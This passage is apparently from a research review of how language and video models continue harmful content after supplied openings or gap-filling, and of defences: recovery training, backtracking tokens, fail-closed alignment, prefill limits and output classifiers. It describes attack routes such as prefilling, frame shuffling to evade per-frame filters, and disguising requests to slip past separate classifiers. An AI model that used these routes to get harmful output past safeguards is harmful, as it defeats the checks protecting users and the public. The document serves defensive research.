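Dream shows the pattern most clearly. It almost never answered a plain harmful request, but it filled the gaps in a harmful answer more than 80% of the time, and ordinary refusal training did not change that. Jeung and colleagues also found shallow alignment in the LLaDA family, where the safety-trained models differed from the base model mainly in the first few denoising steps, whatever order the software used to fill the positions.

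A2D starts from harmful answers, masks a random share of their tokens, and trains the model to put an end-of-text token in each masked position. The share varies from almost none to almost all, so the examples cover every stage of generation and every part of an answer. The training also includes safe answers, with their original words as the targets. In the hardest test, the model received a harmful answer with one sentence missing. Dream never filled in the sentence after A2D, but did so more than 60% of the time after each of the other kinds of training.

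A2D slightly worsened the models' performance in ordinary use. LLaDA's score on mathematics and science questions fell from 41.4 to 40.6, and Dream's fell from 57.2 to 55.9. On 70 long prompts that look alarming but are harmless, LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, whereas that of the related model LLaDA-1.5 rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

This is good evidence for the coverage view, since the models learned to stop in the middle of a text and still fill harmless gaps. However, the gap-filling tests closely resemble the training. Against two attacks that reword or disguise the request, A2D cut the attacks' success rates on LLaDA from 77.5% to 12.3% and from 56.5% to 16.7%, still well above the near-zero rates for gaps.

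Defences that act only during generation have done much worse on gaps than on openings. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that DiffuGuard, an earlier defence, cut the success rate of attacks that supply an opening from 44.7% to 14.0% on LLaDA-1.5, but reduced the rate for gap-filling only from 69.0% to 67.0%. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) found that another method, safety-aware denoising, reduced the gap-filling rate on LLaDA only from 78.7% to 77.0%. This may be because the text after a gap still makes harmful content more likely even when the defence weakens the influence of the text before it. Short gaps may also leave no room for a refusal in words, a problem that A2D avoids by using an end-of-text token.

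It is less clear how strongly later text affects earlier text. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed a short agreeable phrase at various points in a 128-token answer before generation began. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests without the phrase, 93.9% with it at the start, and 29.7% with it three quarters of the way through. But the judge scored whole answers, and in one example the model refused first and gave the harmful steps only after the phrase. Part of the effect is therefore ordinary continuation, as with the harmful passages Lyu and colleagues placed inside refusals.

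Wang and colleagues also looked for traces of refusal in LLaDA's unsafe answers. In 98% of them, a refusal word was at some stage the model's top choice for one of the early positions, but the software made such a word final in only 4.1%. The signal lasted about 7 steps on average in unsafe answers and 21 in safe ones. The rest of the text seems to have outweighed the refusal. The 98% may overstate how often the model came close to refusing, because the method for choosing refusal words is loose and, for Dream, picked out "really" and "information". Gap-filling succeeded on only 8.6% of requests to LLaDA in this study, whereas Jeung and colleagues measured 82.1% on the same model and benchmark, so the two set-ups must differ considerably.

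A video generator without refusal training has no such signal to lose. But the A2D result suggests that a model can stop despite pressure from both sides if it has learned an output that means stopping and can use it in any gap. In video, blank frames might serve as that output.

### Checking the event, the frames and the clip

For now, protection in video comes mostly from filters, and one way to improve them is to work out the event a prompt implies before generating anything. Zou and colleagues' defence, TrajShield, uses a language model to divide a prompt into a fixed scene and an action with a beginning, a midpoint and an end. The language model fills in any stage the prompt leaves out. TrajShield then scores each stage for harmful content, for escalation from the stage before, and for what the action is likely to lead to. If the highest score passes a threshold, it rewrites the action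 from the first risky stage onwards and leaves the scene unchanged.

On 700 plain requests across six commercial systems, the defence reduced the rate of harmful videos from 51–91% to 16–21%. A prompt that gives only a beginning and an end calls for filling in the missing midpoint, but Zou and colleagues did not test the defence on the methods of Chen and colleagues or Peng and colleagues. Oddly, when they left out the rewriting stage, Kling produced harmful video for 64% of sequential-action requests, more than twice the 28% they measured with no defence. With 50 requests per category, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

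Checking more frames helps only up to a point. Cao, Guo and colleagues prove that a checker that scores every frame and blocks a clip according to its worst one must treat the clip and any shuffled version of it alike. They then scored all 97 frames of each of 107 harmful clips that had passed the eight-frame check, and caught 35. In the other 72, no frame crossed the threshold. When 110 people rated a sample of the clips that had passed, they would have blocked 70.6% in the original order and 16.0% after shuffling, so most of the harm came from the order of the frames. Given an original clip and a shuffled one, a detector that reads frames in order would rank the original as more harmful 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

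Providers publish little about whether their filters take the order of frames into account. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's safeguards blocked 95.1% of unsafe output involving violence and gore, the lowest rate for any category, and 99.7% involving self-harm, the highest. They let through 94.6% to 99.1% of harmless output, depending on the category. OpenAI's system card gives no separate figure for harm that depends on sequence. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that the checks cover multiple frames and audio transcripts, but a checker that ignores order could cover those too. OpenAI has since shut Sora down, though a restart seemed likely by November, according to DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese trade column.

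Classifiers that process a whole clip can take the order of frames into account, but on a live stream their results come too late. Cao, Ding and colleagues therefore counted how many harmful frames a viewer sees before the system stops. With no defence, unsafe requests led to an average of 46.3 harmful frames out of 81. An image checker running at the full frame rate reduced that to 9.4, and a video-language model that checked every chunk reduced it to 0.9.

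Running the larger model on every chunk takes a lot of compute, so a small detector trained on the generator's internal activity decides which chunks the larger model inspects. With the detector, viewers saw 2.4 harmful frames on average, and the larger model examined only about a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. When the same number of chunks was chosen at random, viewers saw 37.2 harmful frames. The generator's internal activity evidently contains usable information about harm before any frame is visible, even though the generator doesn't use it. Harmful sequences of actions remained the hardest category. When the harm began immediately, viewers saw 3.9 harmful frames, compared with 0.3 for pornography.

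## Whether training can teach a model to stop midway

A2D trained two diffusion models to abandon a harmful answer at any gap they were filling, while still filling the gaps in harmless answers. Most language models write one token at a time, and to stop midway they have to write a refusal that does not follow from the preceding words. If training can make them do this reliably without making their harmless answers less coherent, then in practice a model does not have to lose coherence to become willing to stop, whichever explanation of why models finish harmful content is right.

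### Refusals placed inside harmful answers

The most direct method is to add the missing training examples, in which a harmful answer begins and then stops. Qi and colleagues built 256 of these recovery examples, each made of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The answer can be cut off mid-sentence, and Qi and colleagues point out that the resulting text isn't coherent language.

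They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further by minimising

0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log p(usual answer | harmless request)]

They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens appear only to the right of the vertical bar, so training does not reward the model for writing them. The second term uses the model's earlier answers to harmless instructions to keep it from changing how it handles them.

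Training on these examples cut the share of harmful outputs on HEx-PHI from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. It also reduced the success of attacks that supply no opening, from 36.5% to 18.4% for a computer-optimised suffix and from 54.9% to 11.3% for unusual sampling settings. The drop for sampling settings makes sense because unusual settings make unlikely first words more common, and a model that can recover from a bad first word is less affected. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the trained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training.

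Each of these examples contains a single switch from harm to refusal. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, kept that kind of example and added a term that asks for a refusal at every position of the harmful answer:

−Σ log p("sorry" | request, harmful tokens before position t)

The sum runs over all positions t, so a harmful answer of 200 tokens has 200 places where "sorry" is the right next word. Yuan and colleagues call the combination decoupled refusal training because it no longer ties refusing to the start of the answer. They used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples, and scored the results by hand.

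Two of their tests on Llama 3 70B show what the extra term adds. In one, the model received the request as plain text to complete, without chat markers. In the other, the harmful request emerged only as the model completed code. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Plain text | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0 | 86.0 |
| Harmful beginnings, one switch each | 25.0 | 88.0 |
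| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| Both | 4.0 | 21.5 |

Training on examples with one switch did not improve results on the code test, where the model had to notice the harm for itself partway through. The every-position term helped a lot, but it also provides far more training signal per example, so part of the gain may come from the amount of signal rather than the spread of positions. Yuan and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that the model only needed to see harmful answers during training, by showing that direct preference optimisation on the same safe and harmful answers barely changed the code result.

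Across six attacks, the average success rate on this model fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, while its average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness hardly changed (81.9 to 81.4). But over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer program, rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding only 200 XSTest prompts to the training lowered the refusal rate on the remaining prompts to 18.0%, though average attack success rose to 13.2%. The remaining prompts closely resembled the added ones, so the fix may work less well on other kinds of harmless request.

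### A token that discards the answer

A model that breaks off in mid-sentence has to write something ordinary text almost never contains. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, avoided this with a special reset token. When the model generates the token, the software shows the user only what comes after it. The model can still draw on the discarded text, but it is now at the start of a new answer, where a refusal is coherent.

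The researchers first trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on harmful openings followed by a reset and a safe answer. After this training, Llama reset on only 0.2% of harmful test prompts. They then added preference pairs. In some pairs, the preferred response reset after a harmful opening instead of continuing. In others, a safe answer without a reset was preferred to one that reset needlessly and turned unsafe. After this second stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the prompts.

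When the opening of an answer was supplied (prefilling), Llama trained with resets gave harmful answers 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, the figures were 11.6% and 50.4%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues say the training did not target prefilling, but this slightly overstates how much the attack differs from the training, because the training examples also contain a harmful opening followed by a reset. Attacks less like the training examples succeeded more often. Long prompts from an automated search still worked 37% of the time on Llama and 60% on Gemma.

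The method also makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. When the team sampled ten answers to each plain harmful request, the Llama version without resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the requests, compared with 16% for the version with resets.

On harmful prompts, resets made users wait about a second longer for the first visible word and reduced the system's usable text per second by about 12%. Some resets followed safe openings. Slightly lowering the reset token's score recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

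Discarding a long answer because of one bad passage is wasteful, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any earlier point and replace only that passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model generates one token that names the kind of violation and another that gives the distance to go back. Replacing only the bad passage probably preserves coherence best, because the good part of the answer survives and the replacement only has to fit what precedes it. But all these methods depend on software that acts on the special tokens. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not make the reset token less likely. When they made it much less likely themselves, unsafe answers doubled.

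### Harmful passages in the middle of an answer

Recovery examples and resets both train on harmful beginnings, but Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage deep inside a refusal can also turn the rest of the answer harmful. Their remedy borrows from adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs that currently make it fail. For each refusal, the procedure tries a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random positions. It picks the position where the model is most likely to continue the harmful content rather than restart the refusal, and trains the model to restart the refusal from there. As the model improves at one position, the training moves to another.

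They compared this with recovery examples and ordinary refusal training, each applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for harmful text of four lengths, first when the text opens the answer and then when it appears inside a refusal.

| Further training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 / 76.6 | 80.4 / 80.4 | 81.6 / 83.6 | 84.3 / 85.8 |
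| Recovery examples | 3.8 / 18.4 | 9.0 / 22.3 | 13.2 / 27.6 | 20.9 / 34.3 |
| Late passages | 6.5 / 2.7 | 11.0 / 3.4 | 13.5 / 4.8 | 21.2 / 5.9 |

Training on openings removed about three quarters of the failures at 25 tokens and 60% at 100. This much transfer favours the coverage view, because training on openings should have done little for late passages if each set of examples taught only a narrow exception to a general drive. But training directly on late passages worked far better, so the model had not learned a general rule of stopping wherever harm appears.

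The incomplete transfer is weaker evidence for the single drive than it looks, because every recovery example in this comparison had exactly 50 harmful tokens at the start. Qi and colleagues varied the length. Training on only one length and position is unlikely to teach a model to recover at others.

Transfer in the other direction depended on the model. In Llama-2, training on late passages protected against openings almost as well as recovery examples did. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it protected better than recovery examples against the longest openings (23.1% versus 29.0%). In Gemma-2-9b-it, it protected less well at every length (for instance, 13.8% versus 7.1% at 25 tokens).

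A model can also do well on late passages without learning to stop. In those examples the answer already contains the start of a refusal, so the model can learn to go back to it, which is a form of staying consistent with the earlier text. This would explain why, after the training, 100 harmful tokens succeeded only 5.9% of the time inside a refusal but 21.2% of the time at the start of an answer, where there was no earlier refusal to return to. Placing the harmful passage inside a harmless answer would test this, because the model would have to begin a refusal of its own.

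Lyu and colleagues do not report over-refusal or usefulness alongside these results. They present the method as a first attempt at a defence.

### Using the refusal a model already has

A model may be able to stop midway without new training if it can be made to treat the middle of an answer as the start of one. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, and ordinary refusal training always acts right after them. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted these tokens into the middle of the answer without changing the model's parameters. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the text so far, adds the formatting tokens and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those contain a refusal, the software ends the answer there. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

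In tests on four sets of requests, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the unprotected Gemma-2-9b-it refused at most 1.3% of the time. A version trained on recovery examples refused 47 to 61% of the time, and the unprotected model refused 79 to 94% of the time when the markers were reinserted. The commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening, but more than 95% of the time with the markers, even after a 500-token opening.

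Shallow alignment would predict this result, because the models refuse well at the start of an answer and the markers create a new start. The result also suggests that these models can respond to harm in text they are still writing if something prompts them to reconsider. It doesn't show that they can learn to do so unprompted, since the software controls when that prompt comes.

A second version skips the extra writing and applies a linear classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted markers. It caught 99.7 to 100% of the same cases and flagged 0.4% of the XSTest prompts. The state at the last ordinary token was much less informative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that state became harder to classify as the answer went on, while the state at the markers became easier to classify.

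Recovery training was also easy to undo. In the recovery-trained Gemma, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut refusals after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. With the classifier, refusals stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps. So a developer who adds recovery examples and then lets customers fine-tune the model may lose most of the benefit, even if the customers' data is harmless. But the classifier needs access to the model's internal activity, some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checks off.

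Deng and colleagues used existing components in another way, building on the safety heads and continuation heads they had found. At every step they run the model three times: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. They then choose the next token from

normal scores + α × (safety-amplified scores − continuation-amplified scores)

where α sets the strength. If amplifying the safety heads raises the score of a refusal word by 2 and amplifying the continuation heads lowers it by 1, that word gains 3α.

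In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of the continuation attack from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. Amplifying random heads had little effect. The steered model's score on a test of following precise instructions, such as those about format or length, fell from 72.5 to 61.6.

They then trained a copy of the original model to reproduce the steered model's token probabilities, which is called distillation. The copy needs only one run per token. It did slightly better on safety (8% and 5%), and its instruction-following score returned to 71.9. Ordinary refusal training left that score at 59.2 and was less safe on both sets. Most of the damage to instruction following therefore seems to have come from steering during generation rather than from the safer behaviour itself. But the answers in these safety tests again ended at 32 tokens, so the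 distilled model may only have become better at refusing early.

### Making refusal harder to dislodge

Consistency training relies on the model already giving the right answer to the plain request. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) record that answer and train the model to give it again when the context has changed. For prefilling, the model is trained to give its usual refusal after an opening that agrees to help. The resulting training example is similar to a recovery example, except that the refusal is in the model's own words.

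Their measure is

P(comply | request, opening) − P(comply | request)

so it counts only the compliance that the opening adds. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-IT, it fell to 0.0%. The openings used in training came from the same generator and the same list of strategies as the benchmark, so the result says more about familiar kinds of opening than about new ones.

Gautam and colleagues also tried three versions that match the model's internal activity instead of its output, and none was viable against prefilling. This is probably because the prefilled opening comes after the request and so, as Kwon pointed out, cannot change the model's internal state at the request. A method that compares those states therefore has nothing to correct.

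Short, innocuous facts about a person can lead a model to take on that person's identity and values. In a different part of the study, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B-IT on 200 prompts about a single harmful historical figure, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were absent from the training. The coverage view predicts this kind of broad generalisation. However, the model chooses not to adopt a persona at the start of its answer, where refusal training also generalises well.

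Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, took their aim from engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access when one of its parts breaks. They argue that refusal in current models does the opposite, because suppressing a single internal direction is often enough to disable it. Their training finds such a direction, removes it from the model's internal activity, and teaches the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the next direction and removes both, and so on for up to ten rounds. With Q holding perpendicular directions of length one that span everything found so far, the removal is

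h′ = h − QQᵀh

This extends the edit that Arditi and colleagues made from one direction to several. The model therefore has to learn a new mechanism for refusal in each round.

The training included no harmful openings, so prefilling tests whether its effect transfers. Across five models and openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% in both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, but still 83.5 to 87.5% in Llama-3-8B.

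Llama-3-8B was also the most robust of the five models against six attacks that change only the prompt, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. Yet its refusal gave almost no protection once someone else had begun the answer. This is hard to explain if both kinds of attack work through the same mechanism, at least in that model. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training on supplied openings. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, had already combined the two approaches by removing the refusal direction at random places during training and including harmful openings in the training data.

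### Scoring the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI described safe-completion training, which it used for GPT-5. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, then either help fully or decline. Safe-completion training uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on the answer, roughly a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. An unsafe answer therefore gets a low reward however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can get a higher reward than a flat refusal. The method is mainly meant for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, where general information may be fine but detailed instructions may not be.

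The score covers the whole answer, so a model that starts well and drifts into dangerous detail loses reward, which encourages it to hold back partway through. It may also need to do so more often, since it now starts answering many requests it would once have declined.

This training probably helps less when someone else has begun the answer. As with other reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, and those will rarely contain the kind of opening an attacker supplies. Also, because the scores are multiplied, an opening harmful enough to bring the safety score to zero makes the product zero whether the model stops or carries on, so training doesn't favour stopping. A safety score that falls gradually with the amount of harmful detail would avoid this second problem.

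### Harmful words that remain likely

All of this training makes refusal the most probable next step, but the harmful step may still be more probable than most other alternatives. Suppose that after recovery training, a model given a harmful opening assigns a probability of 0.97 to the first word of a refusal and 0.01 to the first word of the harmful continuation. The training penalty on the refusal word is −log 0.97, or about 0.03, so further training on this example would change the model very little. Yet the harmful word may still be the second most likely in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand.

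*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, objects to recovery examples mainly because someone who controls how the software picks tokens can skip the refusal and choose a less likely word. The paper reports that this extracts harmful content from models trained on recovery examples.

How much this objection matters depends on who runs the model. When a company hosts it, the company's software picks the tokens and users ordinarily cannot override those choices. Users of an open model control everything, but they can also fine-tune the refusals away, as Qi and colleagues did in a handful of updates. The objection therefore limits how much recovery training can protect open models, but it doesn't show that the training fails elsewhere. It also shows that the training teaches a preference for stopping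 and leaves the ability to continue in place, as we would expect on both the single-drive view and the coverage view.

The proposed remedy uses the ranking of candidate words as well as their probabilities, and is meant to push harmful words far down the list. It does this by penalizing attention to the harmful opening during training. Kwon's attention test independently suggests that this attention is a good target. The paper reports, at best, a 4.7-fold improvement in a standard harmfulness score under this attack, across three open models. Unlike the other approaches here, the remedy weakens the attention that sustains the harmful continuation instead of training a stronger response against it.

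### What the training costs

Developers tend to tune their own method well and choose the tests that measure its drawbacks, so comparisons by other researchers are useful. Coalson and Hong trained or obtained versions of their five models that had been trained on recovery examples, and tested them alongside their own versions. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that each model answered, then its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation.

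| Model | Before | Recovery examples | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 / 6.0 | 30 / 5.0 | 46 / 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 / 6.4 | 26 / 3.8 | 92 / 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 / 6.8 | 40 / 4.0 | 88 / 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 6.8 | 100 / 6.8 | 76 / 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 / 7.0 | 98 / 4.8 | 96 / 7.1 |

These losses are much larger than the 2.3-point drop in Qi and colleagues' own comparison. Llama-3-8B went from answering nearly all the harmless prompts to refusing about three quarters of them. Gemma-2-9B doesn't seem to have refused more harmless prompts, but it also gained little protection, since the average success rate of the six prompt attacks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Its accuracy on a group of reading and reasoning tests still dropped from 67.5% to 51.4%.

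Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from the training data. Coalson and Hong's training included 200 other prompts from XSTest, while the usual form of recovery training includes none. Together with Yuan and colleagues' result, this suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on whether the training includes harmless requests that look dangerous, and much less on whether the model learns to stop midway. Developers can presumably fix most of the over-refusal.

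The lower conversation scores are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 7.0 to 4.8 without refusing more of the alarming prompts, so over-refusal does not explain its loss. Learning to stop may have made the model less coherent in conversation. It may also have picked up the style of its training answers, or its training settings may have been poorly chosen. The fail-closed version of the same model scored 7.1, but its training contained no abrupt switches, so its score doesn't establish whether those switches caused the drop. Backtracking training did contain them, and Llama-3-8B's score on the same benchmark rose from 6.7 to 7.1, while Gemma-2-2B's fell from 5.2 to 5.0. Evidently, learning to break off need not make a model less coherent.

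These scores don't show how often a model would wrongly stop partway through a long harmless text. MT-Bench answers are short, and so are the mathematics and knowledge questions in the other tests. Even a small chance of stopping by mistake adds up over a long text. If a model wrongly stops once in every 1,000 stretches of 100 tokens, and the mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of 5,000-token reports (1 − 0.999^50) and about 63% of 100,000-token novels. In a test of single questions, the same model would make this mistake less than 1% of the time.

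The closest evidence so far, from A2D on long alarming prompts and from Ackerman and Panickssery on long harmless conversations, is mixed. A proper test would have models write complete novels and reports before and after the training, and count both interruptions per thousand tokens and lapses in plot or argument. The kind of stop would also matter, because a false alarm that ends the text deprives the reader of the rest, while one that makes the model go back a sentence and try again may do almost no harm.

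## Whether protection has to sit outside the model

Training can make a model far more likely to stop midway, but harmful continuations still have some probability, and an attacker needs only one context that makes them likely again. A model is useful because it can continue almost any text, including text unlike anything in its safety training, and developers can't list every context in which a harmful continuation fits. If some context can always make harmful continuations likely, safety has to come from outside the model, such as from limits on what users can send and separate programs that inspect the text.

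### A proof that a long enough prompt succeeds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before the model has received a prompt. Afterwards, the odds that the text comes from the bad source are

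[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)]

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad source therefore shifts the model towards it, as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad source averages no more than some negative value γ after any prompt. They also assume that each sentence from the bad source raises the log of those odds by more than β on average. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

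(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence scores below γ + ε on average.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour rarer gives little protection. If α is two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three.

Common safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't remove the problem. If the provider puts safety instructions first, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the software samples n answers and returns the best, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is between one and two for a thousand answers in the example. In a conversation, the user has to write more in total, because the model tends to stay consistent with its own well-behaved replies, which count as evidence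 for the good source.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-13B-chat by fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable and prompting the original with text sampled from that copy. They estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, and it did change at about that length. A default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviour tested was the expression of attitudes in single sentences, which is very different from writing a complete harmful procedure.

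### What the proof assumes

The formula for P assumes very little, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. The demanding assumption is that the bad source keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. Suppose training produced a model that refused at least half the time in every context, and count each refusal as +1. The average score could never fall below zero, so by the theorem this model could not contain a bad source of the assumed kind. The theorem therefore leaves open whether such a model is possible, but it shows that a model cannot be safe if training has made a persistently bad component rare without removing it.

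Experiments on long runs of examples help show which of these training achieves. Ordinary safety training left the slope of Anil and colleagues' power law unchanged, much as if it had only lowered α. Ackerman and Panickssery achieved a flatter slope, which is the closest to an answer so far, but only for runs of up to 48 examples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different limit, the best result that any alignment method could reach with a given base model and reward.

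Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base version.

The theorem covers only the next sentence, so a model that writes one harmful sentence and then stops still counts as a failure. Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, with different values of α and β. An attacker also has no direct access to the bad source, although a fine-tuned stand-in was good enough in their experiment.

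The theorem describes only models whose answers always reach the user, which is an important limit when applying it to outside protection. Software that returns the best of n answers has to return one even if all of them are harmful, whereas a filter can return nothing. An attacker then also has to get past the filter, and the theorem does not establish how hard that is.

### Taking away the supplied opening

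A provider can stop users from writing the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. From the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onwards, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says this is because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and it gives no safety reason.

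Anthropic's guide offers a replacement for each use of prefilling. Developers who need JSON can use structured outputs, a feature that constrains the answer to a given format. Those who don't want a preamble can ask the model to leave it out. To resume an interrupted answer, they can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue. The guide also lists avoiding unnecessary refusals as an old use, and now recommends clear prompting instead. Some developers had evidently been using prefilling to avoid refusals of harmless requests, the same effect attackers wanted for harmful ones.

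The change closes the most direct route, and it applies on at least one other company's platform. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks user, cormierjohn, reported the same kind of error on Databricks with Claude Opus 4.7. But older Claude models still accept prefills, and developers can still insert assistant messages earlier in a conversation, which lets them invent a run of compliant answers. They can also put a half-written text in a user message, although Tsui's results suggest that a model is less bound by text in the user's turn than by text in its own.

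A newer check offers only limited protection against invented histories. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the API detects whether anyone has changed the earlier conversation since the model produced a given block of reasoning. Anthropic introduced the check to stop people from training other models on Claude's output without permission. A developer can avoid the resulting error by having the API drop the reasoning. The model then answers the altered conversation without it.

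### Reading the request and reading the answer

A classifier outside the model can inspect the request, the answer or both. If it looks only at the request, a disguised request can still affect it, but a supplied opening cannot, as Kwon points out, because the opening comes after the request.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier in each position. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then fine-tuned smaller or equal-sized language models on these examples. The input classifier scores the request. The output classifier estimates, after every token,

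p(complete answer is harmful | answer so far)

and the software ends the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

In the case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a harmful sentence before it refused. The output classifier produces only a number, which never becomes part of the answer, so the software can stop the answer mid-sentence, even halfway through a word. This works only if the software acts promptly. In testing, one apparently successful attack resulted from a fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

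Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. However, Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak found through a bug bounty programme, meaning a method that works across most questions in a domain. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it.

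A later version, focused on chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase that Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time and a safety-trained one 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The small gap between the two models may understate the effect of safety training. The testers had written these prompts to get past a guarded chat model, so the sample probably included few plain requests that its training would have stopped.

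### What separate classifiers missed

Further testing found attacks that worked because neither classifier received the whole exchange. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or get the model to answer in substitute words that seemed innocent without the request. Such disguises often make the answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

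In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the request as the model writes. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activity.

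A probe that judges unfinished answers needs careful training, because two answers can share a harmless opening and only one of them turn harmful later. Labelling every token by how the whole answer turned out pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the positions with the highest scores. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and respond when the harm appears.

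The table compares their four systems. Compute is measured relative to the older pair. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
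| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

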